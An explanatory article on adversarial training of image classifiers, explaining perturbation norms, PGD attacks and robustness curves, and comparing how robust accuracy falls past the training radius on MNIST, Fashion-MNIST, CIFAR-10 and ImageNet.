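# Adversarial robustness beyond the training radius, and how to measure gradual degradation

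## Adversarial training, the perturbation radius and the robustness curve

Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a machine learning model keeps giving correct outputs when someone deliberately alters its inputs to cause errors. Most research concerns image classifiers, usually neural networks, which assign a picture a label such as "cat" or "truck". An attacker can often make a classifier output the wrong label by changing a picture too slightly for a person to notice. The most widely studied defence is adversarial training, in which the network learns from pictures that an attack has altered. Whoever trains the network must first set a limit on the size of these alterations, called the training radius. Researchers usually test the trained network at the same radius.

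A real attacker can make changes larger than the training radius. Beyond that radius, accuracy might keep falling at the same pace, or it might collapse almost at once. Two networks with the same accuracy at the training radius can differ completely in this respect. Distinguishing them requires measuring accuracy at many radii and some way to describe how fast it falls.

### Adversarial examples and the size of a change

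Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that a barely visible change to an image could make a network misclassify it. The altered image is called an adversarial example. The researchers found the change by searching for whatever most increased the network's prediction error, and the same change could also fool a second network trained on a different subset of the data. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the example of a classifier that correctly labels a picture of a panda but gives a different label to a second picture that looks identical to a human.

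Random noise would almost never produce these worst-case changes. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) attributed the weakness to the nearly linear behaviour of neural networks and used that explanation to design a fast attack. They then included the attacked images in the network's training, an early form of adversarial training, and it made fewer errors on its test set.

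A norm measures the size of a change to an image as a single number. The change, δ, is a list with one entry for every pixel value (three per pixel if the image is in colour), on a scale where black is 0 and full brightness is 1. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest entry, ignoring its sign. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, the ℓ1 norm adds up the sizes of all the entries, and ℓ0 (not strictly a norm, but commonly treated as one) counts the entries that differ from zero. If an attacker brightens one grey pixel by 0.3, darkens another by 0.4 and leaves the rest alone, the change has size 0.4 in ℓ∞, 0.5 in ℓ2, 0.7 in ℓ1 and 2 in ℓ0.

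The perturbation radius, ε, is the size of the largest perturbation the attacker may use, measured in a stated norm. Under ℓ∞, as Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) explain in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, no individual pixel may change by more than ε. Every pixel may change by that much at once, however, so a small ℓ∞ radius can permit a large Euclidean change, up to $\sqrt{d}\,\varepsilon$ for an image with $d$ pixel values. For grey images of 28 by 28 pixels the maximum is 28ε, which *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) uses to explain why its ℓ∞ tests probe much larger displacements than its ℓ2 tests. Radii in different norms therefore cannot be compared directly.

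Most benchmark results come from three datasets. MNIST has grey-scale images of handwritten digits, 28 pixels on a side, and its usual ℓ∞ radius is 0.3. CIFAR-10, which Krizhevsky describes in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, and its usual radius is 8/255. ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs, and benchmarks normally use a subset with 1,000 categories and a radius of 4/255. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a radius of 8/255 is eight steps, about 3% of the range. MNIST's 0.3 would be 76.5 steps.

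These particular values are less well justified than their wide use suggests. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) took the radii in *RobustBench*, the paper behind a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, from earlier literature. They wrote that researchers choose radii so that the correct label should stay the same for every image within reach. That is a reason to keep the radius below some limit, but not to choose 8/255 over 6/255 or 10/255. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, knew of no published reasons for the exact choices. Researchers have since kept using these values largely out of habit. *SORA* (2026), a paper on faster adversarial training, adopts 8/255 for most of its datasets with the remark that all previous works did something similar.

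### How adversarial training works

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training the form that most later work builds on. They wrote it as a minimum over a maximum, which for an ℓ∞ attacker reads:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\right]$$

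Here $x$ is an image, $y$ is its correct label, and θ stands for all the network's adjustable weights. The loss $L$ grows as the network assigns less probability to the correct label. In the inner maximum, the attacker picks the change δ, no larger than ε, that raises the loss on this image the most. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ averages the result over images and labels drawn from the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$. In the outer minimum, the trainer adjusts θ to make that average as low as possible. Ordinary training is the same expression with δ fixed at zero.

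If training could drive the whole expression close to zero, almost no allowed change could fool the network, so Mądry and colleagues present the formula as a concrete security guarantee. The guarantee covers only changes of size ε or smaller, because the maximum is taken only over those changes.

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a network of useful size. Projected gradient descent (PGD) approximates it by repeating one update:

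$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{\varepsilon}\left(x^{t}+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\right)\right)$$

The current altered image is $x^t$. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the direction in which a small change to each pixel value would raise the loss. The attack keeps only the sign of each entry, so every pixel with a non-zero gradient moves up or down by the same step size α. The projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ then moves any pixel that differs from its original value by more than ε back to that limit. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) also describes the common practice of starting the attack from a random point inside the allowed region and clipping every pixel to the range from 0 to 1 after each step.

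With a radius of 8, a pixel with value 120 on the 0–255 scale may end anywhere from 112 to 128. If the attack starts at 120 with a step size of 2 and the gradient is positive every time, the pixel moves to 122, 124, 126 and 128. The fifth step would take it to 130, but the projection returns it to 128. A pixel that starts at 253 can rise only to 255, because clipping keeps it on the scale.

Training then alternates between the two players. For each batch of images the procedure:

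1. picks a random starting point within ε of each image,
2. runs a fixed number of PGD steps on each,
3. updates θ by ordinary gradient descent, using the altered images with their original labels.

The third step needs justification, since the best attack changes whenever θ does. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, justifies it in the smooth case, where the gradient at the attacker's best choice is a valid direction for reducing the outer objective. Real networks have kinks, and PGD finds only approximate maxima, so the theorem does not strictly apply. Mądry and colleagues relied on experiment instead and found that the loss on attacked images fell consistently during training. They also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. This is decent evidence that PGD is close to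 the best gradient-based attack, though a rare, much worse perturbation that gradients fail to reach could still exist.

For MNIST, Mądry and colleagues used 40 PGD steps of size 0.01 at radius 0.3, and for CIFAR-10 seven steps of size 2 at radius 8 on the 0–255 scale. In both cases the steps add up to more than the radius, so the attack can reach the edge of the allowed region from the original image. Training with fewer steps takes less time. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* reports that one pass through the training data took 7.8 seconds with a single PGD step and 110.5 seconds with 40. But when Mądry and colleagues trained with a single-step attack at large radii, the network overfitted to that attack and had no resistance to PGD.

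Adversarial training has many variants. Durgule, for instance, gives equal weight to the losses on clean and attacked images, and trains separate networks at radii 0.1 and 0.2 on a dataset of clothing images. Like the original recipe, these variants use a single number ε, which the trainer fixes in advance and applies to every image.

### Robust accuracy

Robust accuracy at radius ε is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly under every change of size up to ε. Croce and colleagues note that computing it exactly is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so in practice researchers attack the classifier and count the images it still labels correctly. This gives an upper bound, since a stronger attack might cause more errors. For example, at radius 0.3, the same MNIST network from Mądry and colleagues had an accuracy of 93.2% against one run of 40 PGD steps and 89.3% against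 100 steps with 20 restarts.

Even with that reservation, adversarial training greatly improves robustness at the radius it targets. A normally trained MNIST network of the same design reached 99.2% on clean images and 6.4% against the single-step attack at radius 0.3. On CIFAR-10, which has been harder, the 2017 network scored 87.3% on clean images and 45.8% against 20 PGD steps at 8/255. By July 2026, the best entry that Bunzel (2026) lists in *VanillaBench*, a comparison of 186 robust models with ordinary ones, had 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy at the same radius. The robust accuracy comes from AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that RobustBench uses as its standard test. Average robust accuracy in that comparison was 53.44% over 98 CIFAR-10 models and 46.69% over 30 ImageNet models at 4/255.

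All of these are accuracies at a single radius, nearly always the one used in training. To see how the model behaves at smaller and larger radii, one can instead take a fixed image and find the smallest change that fools the model.

### Minimum fooling distance and the robustness curve

For a classifier $f$ and an image $x$ with correct label $y$, the minimum fooling distance is the size of the smallest change that produces a wrong label:

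$$d(x)=\min\{\|\delta\| : f(x+\delta)\neq y\}$$

If the classifier already mislabels the untouched image, no change is necessary and the distance is zero. The robustness curve then follows by counting. In the notation of Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, it is the share of the $n$ test images whose distance exceeds ε:

$$\rho(\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{I}\left[d(x_i)>\varepsilon\right]$$

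where $\mathbb{I}$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. This is robust accuracy under another description. An image counts as correct at radius ε exactly when no change of size ε or less can fool the model, and that is the same as saying its distance is greater than ε. At ε = 0 the curve gives clean accuracy. One list of distances therefore contains the robust accuracy at every radius, and Carlini and colleagues point out that sorting the list is enough to draw the whole curve. Special attacks that search for the smallest fooling change supply estimates of the distances.

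Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, proposed viewing robustness as a function of the radius. Like Risse and colleagues, they plot the share of images that an attacker can make the classifier get wrong. This share is 1 − ρ, so their curves rise where ρ falls. Göpfert and colleagues also define a second curve that ignores the correct label and records how far each image is from any change of prediction. That curve starts at zero error even for a poor classifier, so it is useful for studying decision boundaries but does not show accuracy.

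The curve ρ can only fall or stay level as ε grows, because any change that fools the model at radius 8 is also allowed at radius 12. Carlini and colleagues use this to check evaluations. If an attack succeeds less often when it is allowed larger changes, the attack is probably faulty.

How steeply the curve falls also has an exact meaning. Between ε and ε + h, for any positive h, the curve loses precisely those images whose distance is greater than ε and at most ε + h. Divide that share by h, let h shrink towards zero, and the result is the density of images at distance ε. In symbols, if $F$ is the cumulative distribution of the distances and $p$ is its density, then

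$$\rho(\varepsilon)=1-F(\varepsilon),\qquad \rho'(\varepsilon)=-p(\varepsilon)$$

Statisticians use the same construction for lifetimes, where the survival function gives the share of patients still alive, or machines still working, after a given time. With a finite test set, the curve drops in steps, one at each distinct fooling distance, but with 10,000 images the steps are too small to see. If the curve drops sharply just past the training radius, many images have fooling distances slightly above that radius, whereas a steady decline means the distances are spread out.

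The bunching can depend on the norm, but Göpfert and colleagues show that it does not for a linear classifier, which computes $w\cdot x+b$ and takes the sign. The distance from $x$ to the boundary is $|w\cdot x+b|$ divided by a constant that depends on the norm. The constant is the ℓ1 norm of $w$ for ℓ∞ distances, the ℓ2 norm for ℓ2 distances, and the largest absolute entry of $w$ for ℓ1 distances. With $w=(3,4)$, $b=0$ and the point (1, 1), the three distances are 1, 1.4 and 1.75, and every other point has its distances in the same proportion. Switching norms therefore only rescales the robustness curve along the distance axis.

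When the decision boundary is curved, the shape of the robustness curve can depend on the norm. Göpfert and colleagues placed points around a parabola so that each lay at ℓ2 distance exactly 1 from it. In ℓ2, all the points therefore fail together at radius 1. In ℓ1 and ℓ∞, the same points and classifier give a staircase-shaped curve, because those distances vary from point to point. Deep networks have far more complicated boundaries than a parabola, so a claim that accuracy "collapses" or "degrades gracefully" is incomplete without the norm.

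### A worked example with ten images

Suppose two models, A and B, were both adversarially trained at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, and we measure the minimum fooling distance of the same ten test images for each model. The distances below are in units of 1/255 and sorted from smallest to largest, so the same position in the two lists may refer to different images.

- Model A: 0, 3, 6, 9, 9, 10, 10, 11, 12, 20
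- Model B: 0, 0, 4, 7, 10, 13, 16, 20, 24, 30

Model A mislabels one image with no attack at all, so its clean accuracy is 90%. Model B mislabels two and starts at 80%. For the accuracy at radius 8, count the distances greater than 8. Model A has seven (9, 9, 10, 10, 11, 12 and 20) and model B has six (10, 13, 16, 20, 24 and 30). An image whose distance equals the radius counts as fooled, because the attacker may use changes up to and including that size. Repeating the count gives both curves:

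| Radius (in 1/255) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 80% |
| 4 | 80% | 70% |
| 8 (training radius) | 70% | 60% |
| 9 | 50% | 60% |
| 10 | 30% | 50% |
| 12 | 10% | 50% |
| 16 | 10% | 30% |
| 20 | 0% | 20% |
| 24 | 0% | 10% |
| 30 | 0% | 0% |

A benchmark that tests only at radius 8 would rank A above B, 70% to 60%. At radius 12, B leads 50% to 10%. The curves cross at radius 9, one step beyond the training radius, where two of A's images fail. Six of A's ten distances lie between 9 and 12, which is the bunching expected from the density argument for a curve with a sudden drop. B's distances are spread fairly evenly from 0 to 30.

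Risse and colleagues proved that a reversal like the one in these ten numbers is possible for any two sets of radii with no member in common. For any such pair, there are a data distribution and two classifiers such that the first classifier has the lower error at every radius in one set and the second has the lower error at every radius in the other. Accuracy at one radius, or at a handful, therefore places no firm limit on accuracy at other radii, except that accuracy cannot rise as the radius grows.

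### Two ratios for the fall past the training radius

Every robustness curve falls, before the training radius as well as after it, and at a large enough radius the attacker can turn the picture into a picture of something else. A drop past the training radius, such as Model B's from 60% at radius 8 to 30% at radius 16, is therefore little evidence on its own that the defence stops working there. Stronger evidence would be accuracy starting to fall faster at the training radius.

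Two ratios help to describe this. Neither is an established metric; they are simple descriptive measures adopted here to put curves from different experiments on a common footing. Write $\varepsilon_t$ for the training radius. The retained fraction is

$$R=\frac{\rho(2\varepsilon_t)}{\rho(\varepsilon_t)}$$

Of the images that withstand every change up to the training radius, it is the share that also withstand every change up to twice that size. The slope ratio compares the average rate of loss on the two sides of the training radius:

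$$S=\frac{\left[\rho(\varepsilon_t)-\rho(2\varepsilon_t)\right]/\varepsilon_t}{\left[\rho(0)-\rho(\varepsilon_t)\right]/\varepsilon_t}$$

A value of 1 means accuracy falls at the same average pace before and after $\varepsilon_t$, and a value above 1 means it falls faster after $\varepsilon_t$. The two intervals have equal width here, so the widths cancel, but the widths matter when an experiment stops at a radius other than $2\varepsilon_t$.

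Model A's retained fraction is 10/70, or 14%. It loses 20 points between radius 0 and radius 8 (2.5 per unit) and 60 points between 8 and 16 (7.5 per unit), so its slope ratio is 3.0. Model B's retained fraction is 30/60, or 50%. It also loses 2.5 points per unit up to the training radius, then 3.75 per unit after it, so its slope ratio is 1.5. The two models decline at the same average rate up to radius 8, and their rates differ only beyond it, in the part of the curve that a standard benchmark leaves out.

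Both numbers are crude. One of B's images has a distance of exactly 16. If it had been 17, B would have retained 67% and its slope ratio would have been 1.0, meaning no acceleration. In a test set of thousands of images, a single image would have little effect on either number, but both would still depend on where the second interval ends. If the measurement stops at radius 12 instead of 16, A's slope ratio doubles to 6.0, because A's whole drop happens before radius 12 and is no longer averaged with the flat stretch that follows.

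The ratios can also disagree, so they should be read together. A curve that falls in a straight line from 80% to 40% at the training radius and zero at twice that radius has a retained fraction of 0 and a slope ratio of 1. The model loses all its accuracy, but at the same rate before and after the training radius. A curve that goes from 95% to 94% and then to 70% at the same radii has a slope ratio of 24, mostly because the model lost so little accuracy before the training radius, and its retained fraction is still 74%.

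Accuracy cannot go below zero, so the slope ratio can never exceed $\rho(\varepsilon_t)$ divided by $\rho(0)-\rho(\varepsilon_t)$. This ceiling varies a great deal between real models. The accuracy of the 2017 CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had already fallen from 87.3% to 45.8% by radius 8/255, so even if it reached zero before 16/255, the slope ratio would be only about 1.1. Accuracy could still drop more sharply within part of that interval, and detecting this would require measurements at closely spaced radii. Bunzel's best CIFAR-10 entry, whose accuracy falls from 93.6% to 75.28%, has a ceiling of about 4.1. The 2017 MNIST network, which went from 98.8% to 89.3% at radius 0.3, has a ceiling of about 9.4, and Mądry and colleagues did observe a sharp drop on MNIST shortly past the training radius.

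## Measured accuracy past the training radius

Mądry and colleagues ran PGD at a range of ℓ∞ and ℓ2 radii against their MNIST network trained at 0.3 and their CIFAR-10 network trained at 8/255, then plotted accuracy against radius. In the caption, they note "a sharp drop shortly after" the training radius for MNIST but don't mention one for CIFAR-10. They published the curves as plots, so the exact figures past the training radius come from later work, which mostly supports the contrast between the two datasets.

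### MNIST

Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban (2020), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations*, wanted to train networks at larger radii than the customary ones. Their baseline for MNIST was a small network that had gone through ordinary adversarial training at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3. Against 200 steps of PGD it scored as follows:

- 98% on clean images,
- 91% at radius 0.3,
- 15% at radius 0.4.

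The network's accuracy falls by 7 points as the radius grows from 0 to 0.3, and by another 76 points from 0.3 to 0.4. Judging by PGD, about three quarters of the test digits have a minimum fooling distance between 0.3 and 0.4. A weak attack can't explain the low accuracy at 0.4, since a stronger one could only lower it further.

Shaeiri and colleagues took a network already trained at a radius of 0.3, trained it for five more passes through the data at 0.4, and measured 94% accuracy at 0.3, 90% at 0.4, and again 98% on clean images. A classifier can therefore withstand changes of 0.4 on most digits, so the baseline's collapse is due to that network rather than to attacks of that size erasing the digit.

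A weak attack could have inflated the 90% figure. Shaeiri and colleagues tried PGD with 1,000 smaller steps, PGD with 2,000 steps that followed the raw gradient instead of its sign, attacks built on other networks, and a brute-force search through 100 million random changes per image. None lowered the accuracy much. The 1,000-step attack was strong enough to expose an inflated result in another network, trained at 0.5, whose accuracy it cut from 80% to 30%.

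The same paper also gives accuracies of 30% and about 60% for the two MNIST networks under an ℓ2 attack of size 5. These differ from the 15% and 90% figures because the norm is different. An ℓ2 attack of this size can turn 25 black pixels white, which is far outside the training radius, or shift all 784 pixels by 0.18, which is well inside it. "Past the training radius" therefore has no single meaning when the test norm differs from the training norm. Mądry and colleagues describe the ℓ2 accuracy of their own MNIST network as quite good even at 4.5. That seems slightly at odds with 30% at 5, though the networks and the attacks both differed.

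Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2018), in *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence*, tested perturbations above 0.3 with a much cruder attack on one of the networks that Mądry's group had released as a public challenge. They added the same number to every pixel, clipped the result to the valid range, and disabled the challenge script's check for changes above 0.3. This is a legitimate ℓ∞ attack, although the attacker chooses only one number and uses no gradient. It mainly makes the background greyer, and a person can still read the digit. Galloway and colleagues report that the adversarially trained network performed worse under this attack than an undefended one. This seems to be partly because the trained network's first layer acts as a brightness threshold.

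### From one dataset to a general claim

Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*, use the phrase "robustness cliff" for a sharp drop in robustness on MNIST when the attack radius is slightly larger than the training radius. They bring it up to answer the common question of what happens when a robust model trained at radius ε is attacked at ε + δ. They do not measure a cliff themselves, but give it as their reason for training over a range of radii. Their paper uses a different measure of the size of a change, based on how much brightness moves between pixels and how far.

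Two other papers from those years make similar remarks in passing. Galloway and colleagues write that performance decays rapidly for perturbations just beyond those seen in training, and cite two earlier papers, one of them Mądry's. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, write that all the defences they compare would tend to have similarly low robustness when the test radius exceeds the training radius. They give no figures, and their reported CIFAR-10 tests stop at 8/255, the training radius.

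All of this is reasonable, but it only weakly supports a claim about adversarial training in general. MNIST is an unusual dataset because its pixels are mostly close to black or white, so it is unclear how far the pattern extends.

### Fashion-MNIST

Durgule found a similar result on Fashion-MNIST, which has 70,000 greyscale images of clothing in ten classes, the same size as MNIST images. The network had only two convolutional layers and a final linear layer. The attack was 20-step PGD with three random restarts, and it counted as successful on an image if any restart fooled the network.

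The network trained at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1 had 86.02% accuracy on clean images, 72.98% at radius 0.1 and 8.35% at 0.2. Durgule's second network, trained at 0.2, had 84.43%, 75.26% and 68.24% respectively. Between radii 0.1 and 0.2, the first network loses 65 points and the second loses 7 on the same images under the same attack. As with the MNIST digits, a network trained at the larger radius can still recognise the clothes at that radius.

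Durgule concludes that robustness does not transfer across perturbation budgets and calls it "highly budget-specific". That description fits this network, although its 8.35% accuracy is still higher than that of the ordinary network, which misclassified all 10,000 test images at both radii. The study covers one dataset and one deliberately small architecture. It kept the version of each network with the highest accuracy on clean images, which may not have been the most robust version. It also tested no radius between 0.1 and 0.2, so the results are consistent with either a sharp drop just past 0.1 or an even decline.

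### CIFAR-10

The most complete figures for colour photographs come from MadryLab's *robustness*, a Python package that students in Mądry's group released in 2019 with a set of pretrained networks. The networks are all ResNet-50s, a standard 50-layer design for image classification. The group trained them at several radii and attacked each one at several radii, producing a grid of accuracies.

The attack was PGD, run with 20 steps and again with 100. The step size was 2.5 times the test radius divided by the number of steps, so the attack could always travel 2.5 times the radius. If the step size had stayed at the value suited to 8/255, a short attack might have failed to reach the edge of the larger regions tested past the training radius, making the network look more robust there than it was.

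These are the accuracies for the CIFAR-10 networks trained with ℓ2 attacks, under 100 steps:

| Test radius (ℓ2) | Ordinary training | Trained at 0.25 | Trained at 0.5 | Trained at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.3% | 92.8% | 90.8% | 81.6% |
| 0.25 | 7.3% | 81.2% | 82.3% | 75.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 62.1% | 70.1% | 68.6% |
| 1.0 | 0.0% | 20.7% | 40.2% | 52.6% |
| 2.0 | 0.0% | 0.5% | 5.0% | 18.1% |

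The network trained at 0.5 loses accuracy at 34, 49, 60 and 35 points per unit of radius over the four stretches between test radii. The training radius falls between the second and third stretches, where the rate rises from 49 to 60, a smaller step than the one before it. The rate changes even less for the network trained at 1.0, which loses 24, 28, 32 and then 35 points per unit, the last of these past the training radius. The fooling distances of these networks therefore form a broad hump and don't cluster just beyond the training radius.

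The accuracy curve of the network trained at 0.25 comes closest to having a bend at the training radius. The rate of accuracy loss rises from 46 points per unit to 76, then to 83. But at twice the training radius, the network still classifies 62% of the test images correctly, compared with 0.1% for the ordinary network.

The protection from adversarial training therefore extends past the training radius. The sharpest drop in the grid is the ordinary network's, which loses 88 points within the first 0.25. That is more than 350 points per unit, several times faster than any of the adversarially trained networks falls at any stage.

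At four times each network's training radius, though, robust accuracy falls to 20.7% for the 0.25 network and 5.0% for the 0.5 network. It can fall below the 10% expected from random guessing because the attacker alters each image to produce a wrong answer.

The ℓ∞ figures come from one CIFAR-10 network, adversarially trained at 8/255. Its accuracy is 87.0% on clean images, 53.3% at 8/255 and 17.6% at 16/255. Shaeiri and colleagues, who also use this network as a baseline, report 1% at 32/255. Accuracy falls by 4.2 percentage points per 1/255 up to the training radius and by 4.5 points per 1/255 from there to 16/255. After that, the decline slows to about one point per 1/255, mostly because little accuracy remains.

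CIFAR-10 accuracy could still drop sharply between 8/255 and 16/255, where the group tested nothing. The MNIST network lost 84% of its remaining correct images when the radius grew by a third. The CIFAR-10 network lost 67% when the radius doubled, so even if all those failures occurred at 9/255, the drop would be smaller than on MNIST. The ℓ2 grid leaves less doubt, because the 0.25 network loses only 19 points between 0.25 and 0.5.

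### ImageNet

The ImageNet networks in the package start from much lower accuracies. For ℓ∞, again with 100 steps:

| Test radius (ℓ∞) | Ordinary training | Trained at 4/255 | Trained at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.1% | 62.4% | 47.9% |
| 4/255 | 0.03% | 33.4% | 33.0% |
| 8/255 | 0.01% | 12.7% | 19.5% |
| 16/255 | 0.01% | 1.4% | 4.8% |

The two adversarially trained networks would tie on a benchmark at 4/255, but the first leads by more than 14 points on clean images and the second leads by 7 at 8/255.

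The networks trained at 4/255 and 8/255 both lose accuracy fastest inside their training radius. The network trained at 4/255 loses 7.3 points per step of 1/255 up to its training radius, 5.2 points per step from 4/255 to 8/255, and 1.4 points per step after that. The network trained at 8/255 loses about 3.5 points per step before its training radius and 1.8 after.

MadryLab also provides an ImageNet network trained at an ℓ2 radius of 3.0. Its accuracy falls almost linearly, by between 7 and 8 points per unit of radius, from 57.9% on clean images to 35.1% at 3.0. The tests stop at the training radius, so they don't measure how accuracy changes beyond it.

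These accuracies are upper bounds, and the bounds are slightly looser past the training radius than at it. Going from 20 PGD steps to 100 lowered the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ network's accuracy by 0.2 points at 8/255 and by 0.5 points at 16/255. The pattern on ImageNet is similar. The group did not try more steps because the differences were small. A different kind of attack could still find errors that PGD misses, and if it found more of them at the larger radii, the true curves would be somewhat steeper past the training radius than the measured ones.

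### Retained fractions and slope ratios

The next table compares the measurements. The MNIST row and the CIFAR-10 row at 16/255 use figures from Shaeiri and colleagues, the Fashion-MNIST row uses Durgule's, and the remaining rows use MadryLab's 100-step results. The last column gives the highest possible value of each slope ratio, which occurs if accuracy is zero by the end of the second stretch.

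| Dataset and norm | Training radius | Clean | At training radius | At twice that radius | Retained fraction | Slope ratio | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞ | 0.3 | 98% | 91% | 15% (at 0.4) | 16% (at 0.4) | 33 | 39 |
| Fashion-MNIST, ℓ∞ | 0.1 | 86.0% | 73.0% | 8.4% | 11% | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 0.25 | 92.8% | 81.2% | 62.1% | 77% | 1.6 | 7.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 0.5 | 90.8% | 70.1% | 40.2% | 57% | 1.4 | 3.4 |
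| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 1.0 | 81.6% | 52.6% | 18.1% | 34% | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 8/255 | 87.0% | 53.3% | 17.6% | 33% | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 16/255 | 75% | 32% | 10% | 31% | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 4/255 | 62.4% | 33.4% | 12.7% | 38% | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 8/255 | 47.9% | 19.5% | 4.8% | 25% | 0.5 | 0.7 |

The second stretch in the MNIST row runs only from 0.3 to 0.4. Twice the training radius would be 0.6, and Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who may change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into a uniform grey. The slope ratio of 33 is the loss of 760 points per unit of radius in the second stretch divided by 23 in the first. Shaeiri and colleagues report whole percentages, so the 7-point loss before the training radius could be anything from 6 to 8, which alone puts the ratio somewhere between 28 and 39. If the second stretch ran to 0.6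 and accuracy reached zero there, the ratio would be 13. All of these values are well above the ratio in every other row.

On MNIST, accuracy drops abruptly past the training radius. On Fashion-MNIST, it collapses by twice the training radius, though the drop may or may not be as abrupt. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, accuracy declines steeply past the training radius, but at nearly the same rate as before it, with slope ratios from 0.5 to 1.6.

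### The floor effect

A network that has lost most of its accuracy by the training radius has little left to lose beyond it, so later losses look small however badly the defence fails. Because of this floor effect, the ImageNet ratios below 1 don't show that those networks degrade gracefully.

The two ratios are connected in a way that shows how it works. The accuracy lost between $\varepsilon_t$ and $2\varepsilon_t$ is the share of images not retained, $1-R$, multiplied by the accuracy at the training radius. Dividing by the earlier loss gives

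$$S=(1-R)\times\frac{\rho(\varepsilon_t)}{\rho(0)-\rho(\varepsilon_t)}$$

The fraction on the right is the highest possible slope ratio from the table, and it depends only on what happens up to the training radius. For the ImageNet network trained at 8/255 it is 0.69, so the network's slope ratio would have been below 1 even if an attack at 9/255 had fooled it on every image. If this network had the Fashion-MNIST network's retained fraction of 11%, its slope ratio would rise only from 0.5 to 0.6. If the Fashion-MNIST network had the ImageNet network's 25%, its slope ratio would still be 4.2. For networks with low accuracy at the training radius, the slope ratio barely distinguishes a collapse from a gentle decline.

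The two ratios appear to show opposite trends across the three ℓ2 networks for CIFAR-10. From the smallest training radius to the largest, the retained fraction falls from 77% to 57% to 34%, which looks like worsening, while the slope ratio falls from 1.6 to 1.4 to 1.2, which looks like improvement. Both calculations are correct. Doubling a radius of 1.0 adds four times as much to the allowed perturbation size as doubling a radius of 0.25, so the network retains less accuracy, and it also has less left to lose by then.

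One way around the floor is to compare the share of correct classifications kept over each stretch instead of the points lost. Of the images that the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ network classifies correctly when clean, 61% are still classified correctly at the training radius, and 33% of those are still correct at twice that radius. For the ImageNet network trained at 4/255, the shares are 53% and then 38%. By this measure, even the ImageNet network does worse in the second stretch than in the first. But shares have the opposite bias and can make a steady decline look like a worsening one. If accuracy falls from 90% to 60% to 30%, it loses 30 points each time, but the share kept drops from 67% to 50%.

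MNIST and Fashion-MNIST differ from the other datasets on both measures. Of the images the Fashion-MNIST network classifies correctly without perturbation, 85% are still correct at the training radius, and 11% of those are still correct at twice that radius. For the MNIST network, 93% are still correct at a radius of 0.3, and 16% of those are still correct at 0.4.

The CIFAR-10 network trained at an ℓ2 radius of 0.25 is the best row for telling a real difference from a floor effect. Its accuracy at the training radius is 81.2%, compared with 73.0% for the Fashion-MNIST network, and its slope ratio could have been as high as 7.0, so there was plenty of room for a collapse. Its slope ratio was 1.6, and it retained 77% of its robust accuracy at twice the radius. High accuracy at the training radius therefore does not by itself lead to a cliff, and the robustness of adversarially trained networks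 does not always collapse past that radius.

These figures do not show whether the dataset explains why some networks collapsed and others declined evenly. The two that collapsed are small networks for greyscale images, while those that declined evenly are 50-layer networks for colour photographs. The comparison also mixes norms, since both collapses are in ℓ∞ and the clearest even decline is in ℓ2. Training a ResNet-50 on MNIST at radius 0.3 and testing it at closely spaced radii would help separate these explanations.

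### Comparison with networks trained for the larger radius

To see how much of the accuracy loss past the training radius comes from training at too small a radius, one can compare two networks at the same test radius, one trained at that radius and the other at a smaller one.

| Dataset, norm and test radius | Trained at a smaller radius | Trained at the test radius | First as a share of second |
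|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞ 0.4 | 15% (trained at 0.3) | 90% | 17% |
| Fashion-MNIST, ℓ∞ 0.2 | 8.4% (trained at 0.1) | 68.2% | 12% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 16/255 | 17.6% (trained at 8/255) | 32% | 55% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 62.1% (trained at 0.25) | 70.1% | 89% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 1.0 | 40.2% (trained at 0.5) | 52.6% | 76% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 12.7% (trained at 4/255) | 19.5% | 65% |

On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, almost all of the accuracy loss comes from the mismatch between the training and test radii, since training at the larger radius would have avoided it. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a network trained at half the test radius still has more than half the accuracy of one trained at the full radius, and most of its accuracy loss also occurs in the network trained at the full radius.

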